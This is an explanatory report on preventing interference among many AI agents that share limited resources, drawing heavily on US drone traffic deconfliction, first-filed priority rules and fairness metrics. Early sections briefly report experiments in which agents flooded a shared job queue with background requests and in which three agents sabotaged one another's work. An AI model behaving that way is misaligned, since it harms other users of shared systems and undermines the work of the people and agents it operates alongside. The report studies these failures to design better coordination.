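# Preventing harmful interference among large populations of AI agents that share limited resources

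## What deconfliction means and why many agents can overload a resource

Deconfliction means arranging the use of a shared resource so that its users do not collide with, block or overload one another. Aviation has long used the word for keeping aircraft apart. The same problem now arises in software, because AI agents run by parties that do not coordinate use the same websites, computing capacity and markets. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions for a user or organisation without asking them to approve each step. An agent asked to book a flight, for instance, searches, compares fares, fills in the forms and pays.

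Definitions of an agent differ from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and included only systems that work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, act on their surroundings and cope with vague instructions. Acting on the surroundings is the criterion that matters for deconfliction, because an agent that does this uses capacity on other people's computers, while a chatbot that answers a question mostly uses its own provider's.

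Agents can get in one another's way without anyone intending it. The simplest case is overload, when demand exceeds capacity at a given moment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Asking more often is a sensible tactic for one agent with a job to finish, but it ruined the queue once every agent did it.

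Blocking can happen with capacity to spare. One user holds a resource and the others have to wait, even if the holder is barely using it. Drones give a clear example. Before a flight, the drone's operator can declare a plan, or operational intent, made up of blocks of airspace that each have an entry and an exit time. Such a block is a reserved volume. An operator could declare one large volume for the whole trip, and would then obstruct other flights in air that the drone crosses in seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US airspace, and the FAA's *UTM ConOps v2* (2020), its design for managing low-flying drones, favours a chain of smaller volumes for this reason. (UTM is unmanned aircraft system traffic management, the digital services that keep such drones apart.)

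Conflicting changes are a separate problem from overload, because adding capacity does not prevent them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents working on one codebase. They did well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one giant task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got them moving again by changing the test setup so that each agent had different bugs in different files. Anthropic's researchers also saw a worse case, in which three agents had instructions to convert the same program into three different languages. The agents began to sabotage one another's work, although nobody had told them to fight.

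### Independent and correlated demand

How often a resource overloads depends on average demand and on whether its users tend to act at the same time. Suppose 100 agents share a service that can handle 50 at once, and each agent requests it with probability 0.4 in any given minute. Average demand is 40, which is below capacity.

If each of the 100 agents independently decides whether to send a request in a given minute, with a probability of 0.4, the number of requests follows a binomial distribution with mean 100 × 0.4 = 40 and standard deviation √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9. The service overloads at 51 requests, more than two standard deviations above the mean, which happens about 1.7% of the time. If all 100 agents instead copy a single decision, average demand is still 40, but in any one minute it is either 100 or zero. The service is then overloaded 40% of the time and idle the other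 60%. Daily totals alone would not show the difference between the two populations.

Real populations will mostly fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the agents form groups of sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, where the members of a group all act alike and the groups act independently of one another. The variance of demand is then p(1 − p) × (s₁² + s₂² + …), with p the probability of a request. Because the formula squares the group sizes, a few large groups account for nearly all the swings; Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, uses the same sum of squares to explain overload in small populations of agents. For the 100 agents above, the results are these:

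| How the 100 agents decide | Standard deviation of demand | Overload at capacity 50 | Overload at capacity 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 4.9 | 1.7% | 0.002% |
| Ten groups of 10 | 15.5 | 16.6% | 5.5% |
| Three groups of 33, 33 and 34 | 28.3 | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| One group of 100 | 49.0 | 40% | 40% |

The last column shows that adding capacity does not always reduce overload. In that column, the capacity-to-population ratio, which is the number of users a resource can serve at once divided by the number that may want it, rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The ten extra places almost eliminate overload when agents act independently, but they make no difference when the agents form three large groups, because any two groups together still exceed the capacity of 60.

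A booking system that admits at most 50 users a minute would prevent overload more reliably than independence alone. If the agents acted independently, the system would occasionally have to postpone a few requests in a busy minute. If they all acted alike, it would have to postpone 50 requests at a time, but it could move them into the many idle minutes and eventually serve everyone, because average demand is only 40 a minute. A good rule can therefore prevent overload even when the agents' behavior is strongly correlated, provided that they can wait and that they obey the rule.

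### Why agents may choose alike

The simplest reason for agents to act together is that they are the same program. Two copies of a deterministic algorithm give the same output when they receive the same input. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied rely on just three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The three-group row of the table is therefore a natural worst case, although it assumes that all agents in a family act together, which is surely too strong.

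*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 16 language models and 301 people answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a flower. When they had no reason to agree or disagree, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. Another condition rewarded them for giving different answers, which put them in the same situation as agents that would do better to spread out over several servers or time slots. Copies of one model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

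Randomising should solve this easily, because an agent that picks uniformly at random among n options has a 1/n chance of matching another agent, whatever the other does. The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing. They matched less often when the instructions told them to list many valid answers and choose one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced matches, but not to the human rate. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and several that reason step by step before answering did better than average, with match rates of 11% to 14%.

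Using different models helps less than one might hope. Pairs of different models in the same experiment agreed 36% of the time when nothing was at stake, still well over twice the human figure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies and designs, which suggests that better models won't bring more variety. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and a shared basic architecture as causes.

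That agents will overload a resource is an inference from these findings, which concern wrong answers and favourite flowers rather than requests to a server. Crowding also requires agents to choose the same thing at the same moment, and agents that work for different people receive different tasks at different hours. For this reason, Anthropic's researchers, who saw 18 of 30 identical agents pick the same name for a new branch of code, expect more variety outside the laboratory. A common signal, such as a price change, an outage or a public forecast, can make the agents' choices coincide again. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, argue that agents on one model may interpret such a signal the same way. None of these studies measured the correlation of real agent traffic, so we don't yet know which row of the table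 applies to a busy website.

Similarity among agents is not always a fault. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question several of the standard objections to having one algorithm make all decisions of a kind. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, copies of one model were far better than people at matching when matching earned the reward (72% against 31%). This ability helps when agents need to settle on a common protocol, but the similarity behind it is a liability when they need to avoid interfering with each other.

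### Before or during, and who decides

Strategic deconfliction changes plans to remove predicted conflicts before an activity starts. A restaurant does this when it takes bookings and offers a later table to the party that called second. Tactical deconfliction resolves conflicts during the activity, as when two people meet in a narrow corridor and one steps aside. Drone traffic management uses both. Operators compare and adjust their plans before take-off, and tactical methods add protection where planning alone is not safe enough. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020), a report on NASA flight tests, divides tactical deconfliction into keeping aircraft a set distance apart and, as a last resort, avoiding a collision.

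Planning ahead is less disruptive because a delay on the ground does little harm, but it requires users to know what they are going to do. The industry disagrees about how much to rely on it. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that the delivery company Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter disagree about strategic and "dynamic" deconfliction.

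Control can also be centralised, federated or decentralised. Under centralised control, one body allocates the resource, as when a receptionist keeps a surgery's only appointment book. Under federated control, several providers allocate it using shared data and common rules, as when several booking sites sell a hotel's rooms and all update one calendar. Under decentralised control, each agent decides for itself, as shoppers do when they choose a checkout queue.

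The FAA's design for drones is federated, and the NASA tests show one way such a system can fail. Rios and colleagues examined 327 live and simulated flights over 23 test runs. Sixteen flights, all simulated, still had unresolved conflicts. They formed eight pairs, and in seven of those a single provider was managing both flights. The researchers guessed that some providers had checked new plans against their competitors' flights but not against their own.

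### Four questions for every case

The following cases come from very different fields, so it helps to ask of each what is scarce, who decides, who has priority, and what happens when someone ignores the rule.

The scarce resource can be hard to identify. In Anthropic's job queue, the agents competed for job slots, but they used up the system's capacity to handle requests. Refused requests also used this capacity, so a limit on accepted jobs would not have addressed the problem. Who decides can follow any of the three broad approaches above, or a mixture of them. A priority rule determines who keeps a plan and who must change when two requests conflict. It may favour the earlier request (known as first-filed, first-served), the emergency flight, or the highest bidder, and each choice gives users a different reason to alter their behaviour.

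Designers are most tempted to leave the fourth question for later. In one NASA run, a real drone took off on a plan that overlapped the plan of a simulated flight already in the air, without the agreement that the protocol required. The organisers then closed a zone of airspace at a couple of minutes' notice and put the real drone on the list of permitted flights. It flew to the zone without updating its plan. The simulated flight was caught inside the zone with no lawful way out, and it had to descend through the real drone's reserved volumes to land. At first, the data made the simulated flight look like the offender, but it had been complying until the other user's rule-breaking forced it to break the rules.

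### Why drone traffic is a useful source

Drone traffic is hard to deconflict for many of the same reasons as agent traffic. Competing firms share the same airspace. The FAA sets the rules and keeps authority over the airspace, but its controllers do not manage individual flights. Instead, highly automated systems exchange plans through software interfaces, and several service providers may cover the same area. The FAA chose this arrangement because it expected that there could be millions of drone flights a day, and that conventional air traffic control could not affordably expand to handle them. Drone operators already use such reservations every day over Dallas. The US rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight is less settled. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December, four days before the rule's legal deadline, that the final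 text was still under federal review.

The comparison with drones is limited, mostly because drones seem easier to coordinate than software agents. Under the FAA's design, an operator who flies a drone beyond the pilot's sight has to share a plan, and the agency can audit the operator's records. No regulator can demand the same of a website's visitors. Companies have to buy aircraft to expand a drone fleet, whereas anyone with an account can start a thousand more agents in minutes. A drone's route is set before take-off, but an agent reading through a website often cannot determine its next request until the current page has loaded.

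## Drone deliveries over Dallas: reserving airspace through competing providers

Flytrex and Wing both deliver food and small goods by drone in the suburbs of Dallas, and some of their delivery areas overlap. In May 2025 they announced that their software had begun to coordinate flights in the overlapping areas automatically. Each company's system reads the other's flight plans and plans its own flights to avoid conflicts. Business Wire's *Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace*, the companies' launch statement, describes this as the first time two US delivery services had shared airspace in this way in daily operations.

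The common rules come from ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), better known as F3548-21. ASTM is an international standards body, and a "UAS service supplier" is a provider of traffic management software for drones. The FAA, NASA and six such providers tested parts of the standard between July 2022 and April 2023. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) concluded that the standard should work among several providers and operators, but that some parts still needed work and the services could advance further only through real operations. Dallas became the place to try the services in real operations.

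### One delivery, step by step

Suppose Flytrex has an order for a house in Wylie, a suburb where Wing also flies. Flytrex picks a route and a time, then sends its provider an operational intent, which consists of reserved volumes of airspace. An operator can hire a provider or act as its own, according to the FAA's guide, *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*.

To find out who else plans to fly nearby, the provider then queries the discovery and synchronisation service, an index that all the providers in a region share. For each flight plan, the index lists only a rough location and the contact details of the provider in charge. Because the locations are rough, the index sometimes returns plans that are near the new one without overlapping it, but it doesn't miss a real overlap.

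Flytrex's provider now asks the other providers directly for their exact volumes and compares them with its own. Two plans conflict if any volume in one shares a single point with a volume in the other while both are in force. Providers share full details only with others that have a reason to see them, so a company does not have to show competitors its whole schedule.

Suppose Wing has already filed a plan that crosses Flytrex's route. The regulator can set priority levels, and a flight at a lower level must plan around one at a higher level. Two deliveries would presumably have the same level. If the regulator forbids conflicts within a level, the plan filed first stands, so Flytrex has to change its own. This rule can favour whoever files early, and ASTM set no fairness requirement in this version of the standard. Flytrex might take off later or fly around Wing's volumes. ASTM deliberately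 left the method open to give providers room to innovate. If no free route exists, the provider cannot accept the flight.

Wing might also change its plan while Flytrex's provider is still checking. Every plan therefore has a version number that changes whenever the plan does, so the system can confirm that a provider is working from current information. Without this check, two providers could each look at outdated plans, find no conflict and accept overlapping flights.

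The plan is now "accepted", and it becomes "activated" when Flytrex starts the flight. From then on the provider, or the operator with the regulator's approval, monitors whether the drone stays inside its volumes. If it leaves them, or its position reports stop for too long, the plan becomes "nonconforming". The provider then adds new volumes to cover where the drone may go, even if they overlap other plans, and alerts the providers of nearby flights. Anyone who files a new plan has to avoid these volumes. Wing must decide for itself what to do about a drone already in the air.

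If the Flytrex drone gets back on course, its plan can return to normal as long as it no longer conflicts with any other plan. If the drone stays off course past a time limit, its plan becomes "contingent" and can then only end.

The earlier plan therefore has priority only before take-off. Once drones are flying, one that has strayed from its plan takes the space it needs and the others have to adapt. There is little alternative, since a drone with a failing motor cannot wait. But the same rule would reward an operator that strayed on purpose to save time. The standard's main protection against this is a second kind of monitoring, which tracks how well each operator keeps to its plans over many flights. An operator with a poor record receives a notice, but any penalty would have to come from the regulator or from the agreement that providers sign when they join.

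The FAA also requires new providers in the Dallas scheme to pass an automated test of their software before the agency's review can proceed. In its 2023 field test report, the FAA found this kind of testing effective.

### How much air a flight holds

Operators have a reason to reserve large volumes of airspace, because a drone is less likely to leave one. But large reservations leave less airspace for everyone else. ASTM aims for each volume to be as small and short-lived as the required level of safety allows.

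The width of a volume depends on how far the drone may be from the planned line. ASTM suggests adding up the errors in the definition of the path, in how well the drone follows it, and in the drone's estimate of its position. The reserved times need a buffer too, because the drone may leave late or meet a headwind. An operator with more accurate drones can reserve narrower volumes and fit more flights into the same airspace, which gives it a reason to invest in accuracy. Sharing volumes also means that only an operator's own provider has to understand how that operator's drones fly. If operators shared only routes, every provider would need a good model of every competitor's aircraft.

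The number of volumes in a route also affects how much airspace the operator reserves. A straight 5 km flight at 20 m/s lasts 250 seconds. If the operator reserves the whole route as one block, with a buffer of 10 seconds before and after, it holds 5 km of air for 270 seconds, or 1,350 kilometre-seconds. (The width and height are the same in both cases, so they can be left out.) If it divides the route into ten 500 m segments, the drone crosses each in 25 seconds, and with the same buffers each segment is held for 45 seconds. The total is 10 × 0.5 × 45 = 225 kilometre-seconds, a sixth as much.

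In general, a route of length L and flight time T, divided into n equal segments that each have a total time buffer of b, takes up L × (T/n + b). The table gives the results for two buffer sizes.

| Division of the 5 km route | Time held, 20 s buffer | Total (km-seconds) | Time held, 60 s buffer | Total (km-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 270 s | 1,350 | 310 s | 1,550 |
| Ten segments of 500 m | 45 s | 225 | 85 s | 425 |
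| Fifty segments of 100 m | 25 s | 125 | 65 s | 325 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few divisions, because the operator must hold every segment for at least the length of the buffer. With a 60-second buffer, ten segments reduce the reserved airspace by a factor of 3.6, compared with six for a 20-second buffer, and they still take up much more airspace. Past a certain point, better timing frees more airspace than finer division. Very fine division also means more computing for everyone who compares plans, so ASTM caps the total number of corner points in a plan.

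The same trade-off would apply to an AI agent that reserved computing capacity for a long task. It could reserve the capacity for the whole task or step by step. But an agent that can't predict how long each step will take needs a large buffer, so it would gain less from reserving step by step than a drone with a fixed route and a steady speed would.

### What the Dallas results test

In June 2026 Flytrex published results from January and February, covering about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace over two suburbs, Wylie and Little Elm (sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries*, 2026). The companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day. The system resolved every conflict between plans, and there were no "airspace conflicts". By January 2026, 17 providers and operators had enrolled in the wider US scheme.

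These are the operators' own figures. Trade-press reports such as *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) attribute them to Flytrex and add no independent data.

It is also unclear what Flytrex means by zero conflicts. In the ASTM standard, a conflict is an overlap between two plans, not a near miss between two drones. If Flytrex uses the word in that sense, the result shows that the software let no overlapping plans through, but it shows little about how close the drones came to each other in the air.

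Traffic looks light overall. Dividing 8,000 flights by 31 days, two zones and ten hours a day gives about 13 flights an hour in each zone. If a delivery took 500 seconds, the time needed to fly 5 km out and 5 km back at 20 m/s, each zone had an average of 1.8 drones in the air. Daily flights rose by 215% from January to February, so if the active days were evenly split between the months, the February average was nearer 20 flights an hour in each zone. There were surely busier periods around mealtimes, and some operations were close together, with a Wing site only 2.2 km from the centre of Flytrex's Wylie operation.

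With so few drones in the air, many plans would never have overlapped. The announcement omits the most useful figures: how many plans had to change, how long those flights waited, and how many the system turned away. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the rule rather than from light traffic.

The 8,000 flights are also too few to rule out a conflict rate that would be too high for a national system. If each flight counts as an independent trial, a run with no conflicts is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one in about 2,700. Reinaldo Negron, Wing's head of traffic management, says in *Scaling up drone operations*, an interview published by the air traffic control trade body CANSO, that the US system supported 500,000 flights in the first five months of 2026. One conflict in 2,700 flights would have meant about 190 conflicts.

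Negron's figure of 100,000 overlapping flights a month is the 500,000 flights averaged over five months, so it probably counts every flight in the system, including many that went nowhere near a competitor's drone. Negron concludes that existing services are ready for commercial scale. The Dallas data support the narrower claim that the rule works among cooperative companies in light traffic, but they don't show where it would start to fail.

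### When operators stay out or stray

Simulations can test heavier traffic. *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* (Evans, Egorov Nova and colleagues), a study by Airbus and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, modelled 100 to 600 flights an hour. In the simple version, drones flew out and back at random over a square 25 km across. The harder version covered a square of Denver 5 km across, where half the flights delivered parcels from warehouses and the rest included inspections of roads and railways. Even the lightest Denver traffic, 100 flights an hour, was several times the Dallas average. When a new plan overlapped an existing one, the software delayed the new flight's departure until its path was clear.

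When everyone took part and drones stayed inside their volumes 95% of the time, there were about 99% fewer mid-air collisions than with no coordination. This held in both versions and at every traffic level. It roughly agrees with ASTM's safety analysis, which estimates a reduction of 99% to 99.9%.

Collisions can still rise with traffic even when the percentage reduction stays constant, because the number of pairs of drones that could meet grows with roughly the square of the number of flights. If collisions grow in the same way, ten times as many flights produce a hundred times as many collisions, which cancels out a 99% reduction. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator could set a tolerable number of collisions and cap traffic to match. They report no waiting times, so their results cannot show at what load operators would find the delays unacceptable.

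The collision figures are also partly estimates, because collisions were too rare to count reliably. The researchers counted how often two drones came within 42.5 m of each other, then estimated how many of these approaches would end in a collision. For this they used the ratio of collisions to close approaches in runs with no coordination, which may be different when drones follow coordinated plans.

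The safety benefit depended heavily on participation. When only 75% of flights took part, the benefit fell by 25% in the simple version and by 41% in Denver. Suppose there would be 100 collisions a year without coordination, and full participation prevents 99 of them. A 25% drop in the benefit would raise the number of remaining collisions from one to about 26, and a 41% drop would raise it to about 42.

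The Denver result is close to what a simple probability calculation predicts. Coordination protects a pair of flights only if both take part. If each flight does so with probability p, the protected share of pairs is p², which at 75% participation is 56%. About 44 of the 100 collisions would remain. The same formula leaves 11 collisions at 95% participation and three at 99%, which is still triple the number at full participation. The simple version did better than the formula predicts, and Evans and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the traffic may explain the difference between their two results. If 95% of the AI agents on a shared service joined a reservation scheme, about a tenth of the pairs would still be unprotected.

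Conformance mattered much less, at least within the range tested. Raising it from 95% to 99% made little difference in the simple version, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison for Denver. They also did not simulate rates as low as 80% or 50%. *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*, a summary of the work by Airbus's Acubed unit, describes 95% as in line with the ASTM standard.

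The kind of deviation matters as well as the rate. The simulated drones strayed because of random errors in speed, heading and altitude, and these small deviations did limited harm in a well-designed system. The simulations did not test what happens when drones lose power or meet a storm, or when operators ignore their plans to save time. ASTM's analysis lists the rate of abnormal events as one of the two main influences on safety, along with participation. This does not contradict the simulations, because ASTM's definition of such events includes drones that can no longer follow their plans at all.

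### Aircraft that file no plan

Aviation Week reports that Wing, a drone company, and Robinson, a helicopter company, disagree about planned and in-flight separation. The scope of the ASTM standard helps explain why two such companies might disagree. The standard covers conflicts between the plans of participating drones. It does not cover in-flight conflicts, drones outside the system, or crewed aircraft, except where an authority has marked out a volume for a planned crewed flight. A helicopter that drops to 300 feet to inspect a power line would usually not appear in anyone's plans.

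For this reason the FAA requires every drone operator to have a separate way of avoiding crewed aircraft, whether or not it uses a traffic management provider. The operator can post people to watch the sky or use an approved detection system. Some in-flight separation is therefore necessary, but it is an open question how much drones should rely on it to avoid each other, since those conflicts can also be prevented by planning ahead. Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* reports Skypuzzler's view that in-flight methods could be needed as traffic grows beyond today's relatively low density. Skypuzzler has an interest in that view because it is developing a product for this purpose, just as Wing has an interest in showing that the present system is enough. The density estimate for Dallas at least supports the premise that traffic is still light.

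Crewed aircraft are easy for drones to avoid in Dallas. In an interview in Commercial UAV News' *A Closer Look at the Dallas Fort Worth UTM Key Site*, a project participant explained that the drones would fly in an area where all crewed aircraft must carry ADS-B, equipment that broadcasts their position. Drone operators can use this signal to keep clear of them. Many other places don't require aircraft to carry ADS-B.

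The FAA has proposed to deal with the gap by changing who gives way. As Ryan explains, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones under certain conditions. They would keep their right of way near airports and heliports, in the busier kinds of controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. This priority rule would give pilots a reason to buy equipment that broadcasts their position, but it would also require those without it to avoid small drones that may be very hard to see. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, has opposed the change, and a coalition that includes helicopter pilots signed its submission. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, also found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

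### Rules still in draft, in the US and Europe

The right-of-way proposal belongs to Part 108, the planned US rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to the CANSO interview, the rule would also require drones to deconflict their plans with one another over populated areas. Participation there would then no longer be voluntary, which matters because the benefit shrinks quickly when operators stay out.

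The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 and sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. It was still under review when the legal deadline passed on 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the rule takes effect, operators need individual waivers or exemptions.

A companion proposal, Part 146, would certify companies that provide data services to drones, including keeping their flight plans from conflicting. When the FAA submitted the final rule, Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its contents were not yet public. The review was still going on in December and no text had been published, so it was unclear whether Part 146 had been kept.

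Lint, a regulatory specialist at the Boeing company SkyGrid, wrote in July 2026 as if Part 146 might be dropped. Lint argued that without it, operators would have to build their own data services or fly without certified ones, and pointed out that a 2024 law requires the FAA to set up a way to approve outside providers, with or without Part 146. SkyGrid develops such services and would benefit from the certificate. The warning also seems a little too strong, because the Dallas providers already work under letters of acceptance, which the FAA issues after assessing a service's value for safety, and they could presumably continue to do so. But a letter of acceptance is not a certificate, and approving providers case by case is a slow way to build a national network.

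Europe wrote its rules first but has had much less traffic under them. Its system, U-space, relies on certified providers and on airspace that the authorities designate. The CANSO article reports that the European Union's aviation safety agency issued its first provider certificate only in 2025, to ANRA Technologies, and that Europe still has no designated U-space. Trials in Switzerland have succeeded, but nothing has come close to commercial scale. By comparison, about 15 companies in the US scheme were flying some 5,000 times a day. A proposal for a "U-space Light" would let European operators use automated risk maps while the full provider networks mature.

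Negron credits the American approach, in which operators agreed on working practices in one area and the regulator wrote permanent rules later. This explanation is plausible, but Negron is an executive of the company that has gained most visibly from the approach. Wing and Flytrex also delivered in overlapping areas, so they had a practical reason to share their plans before any rule required it.

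## Two drone operators, one filing early: what first-filed priority does

Giving priority to the plan filed first rarely matters in traffic as light as that over Dallas, but it matters a great deal in heavy traffic, particularly if one company can file its plans earlier than another.

### From a queue to a booking list

Aviation has long used first-come, first-served for runways and busy airspace. The rule suits a physical queue. *Evaluating Fairness in UTM Architecture and Operations* (Sachs, Evans and colleagues, 2020) points out that reordering aircraft at the last minute would be impractical and perhaps dangerous.

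A physical queue also limits what anyone can claim. An aircraft waiting for a runway can hold only one place, and it must spend time in the queue to keep it. An operator filing in advance can claim many places at once, hours before it needs them, and gives up almost nothing to do so. First-come, first-served then becomes first-filed, first-served, which favours whoever knows its plans earliest over whoever has waited longest.

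Suppose a parcel company files at 9:00 for a flight at noon. A restaurant receives an order at 11:50 and wants to fly at 11:58, on a path that would cross the parcel drone's. Under first-filed priority, the restaurant's drone has to wait, although it would have left first. If priority went by departure time, the parcel drone would wait instead.

### A 30-minute head start

Evans, Egorov and Munn simulated this contest for Airbus in *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*. Two delivery companies had warehouses 12 km apart and served the same area. Each received between 25 and 250 delivery requests an hour. One filed each flight at the moment it wanted to leave, while the other filed up to 30 minutes ahead. The flight filed first always had priority. The software could change only departure times, so the flight filed later stayed on the ground until its whole path was clear.

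At 25 requests an hour, average delays never exceeded nine seconds. At 50 and 100 an hour, the late filer waited less than two minutes on average, even with its rival filing half an hour ahead. At 250 an hour, the late filer's average delay rose to more than an hour and 45 minutes, and the early filer's was just over 30 minutes. A company with no competitor averaged a delay of about six minutes at that rate.

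The late filer does so badly because its rival's filings also restrict the later departures it could switch to. If its path is blocked at noon, for example, the rival has already filed every flight up to 12:30, so each later departure has to fit around those flights too. The early filer's long delay is more surprising. It probably occurs because a delayed flight keeps the priority of its filing time. Once the late filer's flights are waiting for more than half an hour, they already hold many of the departure times after 12:30, and the early filer has to work around them.

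A delay of an hour and 45 minutes mainly shows that the airspace was full. In a steady state, the average number of flights waiting equals the request rate multiplied by the average wait, so the late filer would have had about 440 flights (250 × 1.75) waiting at its warehouse. No delivery company would keep accepting orders with that backlog. The rule stops working somewhere between 100 and 250 requests an hour for each company, but the researchers ran no simulations in that range. Average traffic in Dallas is far lower, at roughly 13 flights an hour in each zone.

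The exact threshold depends on several simplifications. The simulation left out return flights and compared exact flight paths, which take up less airspace than reserved volumes. Both choices make the delays look shorter than they would be in practice. Real drones could sometimes fly around each other instead of waiting, which would reduce delays. The layout also matters. When Evans and colleagues simulated air taxis flying between seven landing sites, the late filer waited just over 20 minutes at the highest demand and the early filer about one. The researchers think the deliveries had longer delays because all of a company's flights had to leave from a single warehouse.

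In lighter traffic, a much shorter head start let a company fly almost as if it had no rival. Filing seven and a half minutes ahead was enough at 25 requests an hour, but at 100 an hour the company needed about 15 minutes. Using a separate model from CNA, a US research organisation, Yang, Walker and colleagues also found in 2023 that flights filed at shorter notice tended to fare worse under first-filed priority, as did flights later in the day.

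### Putting a number on unfairness

To compare these cases, Evans and colleagues divide the geometric mean of the operators' delay costs by their arithmetic mean. For two operators with costs P₁ and P₂, the measure is

E = √(P₁ × P₂) ÷ ((P₁ + P₂) / 2)

Equal costs give a value of 1, and E approaches 0 as one operator comes to bear nearly all the cost.

With average delays of 105 and 30 minutes, and cost equal to delay, the geometric mean is √(105 × 30), or 56.1, and the arithmetic mean is 67.5. E, the ratio of the two, is 0.83. If cost instead equals the square of delay, the costs are 11,025 and 900, and E is 3,150 ÷ 5,962.5, or 0.53. The same delays look mildly or very unfair, depending on how much worse a long wait is than a short one.

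The measure also ignores scale, because it depends only on the ratio between the costs. If cost equals delay, waits of 30 and 105 seconds score the same as waits of 30 and 105 minutes. On that basis, the lightest traffic in the simulation scored as the least fair, at 0.35, and the heaviest as the fairest, at 0.85, although the delays in light traffic lasted only seconds.

Evans and colleagues therefore assume that operators barely notice a short wait and cannot tolerate a long one. The cost of a delay grows with its square root up to one minute, linearly from one to five minutes, and with its square after that. The table compares the three versions, with delays in minutes for the mixed one.

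| Average delays of the two operators | E if cost equals delay | E if cost is delay squared | E with the mixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 105 seconds | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 30 and 105 minutes | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 20 minutes | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The mixed cost comes closest to common sense, but the researchers chose its thresholds themselves. An operator carrying blood to hospitals would presumably set them much lower. A regulator would have to decide whose idea of a tolerable delay to use before enforcing a minimum value of E.

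### Limiting how early a request counts

One remedy is to keep first-filed priority but limit how far ahead it applies. US air traffic control does something similar for arriving aircraft, fixing their landing times once they cross a set line called the freeze horizon. A European proposal for drones, which Sachs and colleagues discuss, sets the limit in time. Until a certain point before departure, all ordinary flights have equal priority and their plans can change. After that, a filed plan is frozen and takes priority over any later one.

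With a 250-second horizon and the mixed cost, the worst simulated value of E was 0.95. A different cost function would change this value.

Under a freeze horizon, a company that plans a day ahead would not know whether its flight could leave on time until about four minutes before take-off. A freeze horizon also needs a second rule to settle conflicts between plans that are both filed before the horizon. The simulation could not test such a rule, because only one of the two companies ever filed early. Forbidding companies to file before the horizon would not help, because everyone would then file at the first permitted instant and the company with the fastest computer would get priority.

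AI agents that reserve computing capacity could face a similar cap on how far ahead they can file. The cap would limit the advantage of agents with scheduled jobs over an agent that learns what it needs only as it works, but that agent would still file later.

### Why airlines hid their cancellations

The FAA has already replaced a badly designed priority rule for airlines. When bad weather reduces the number of landings an airport can handle, the agency holds flights at their departure airports and assigns each a landing slot. Before a reform that began in 1998, it assigned slots in order of estimated arrival time. Jensen (1999), in *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*, explains that this could penalise a late flight twice.

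Suppose the weather is delaying every arrival by 40 minutes, and a flight due at 10:00 has a fault that will take 30 minutes to fix. If the airline says nothing, the flight gets a slot at 10:40, which it can still make. If the airline reports the fault, the flight's estimated arrival becomes 10:30 and its slot moves to about 11:10, half an hour later than if the airline had said nothing. Airlines responded by withholding updates, and according to Sachs and colleagues they stopped disclosing cancellations as well as delays. The FAA was then holding landing slots for cancelled flights.

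The reform replaced estimated arrival times with the published schedule. A flight no longer lost its place when its airline reported a fault, and an airline that cancelled a flight could use the slot for another of its own. A further step, called compression, reassigned slots that the airline could not use. Suppose airline A cancels its 10:00 arrival, and its next flight has the 10:30 slot but could land as early as 10:20. Airlines B and C hold the slots at 10:10 and 10:20. Compression moves B up to 10:00 and C to 10:10, and gives A the slot at 10:20. All three flights land ten minutes earlier, so A also benefits from reporting its cancellation.

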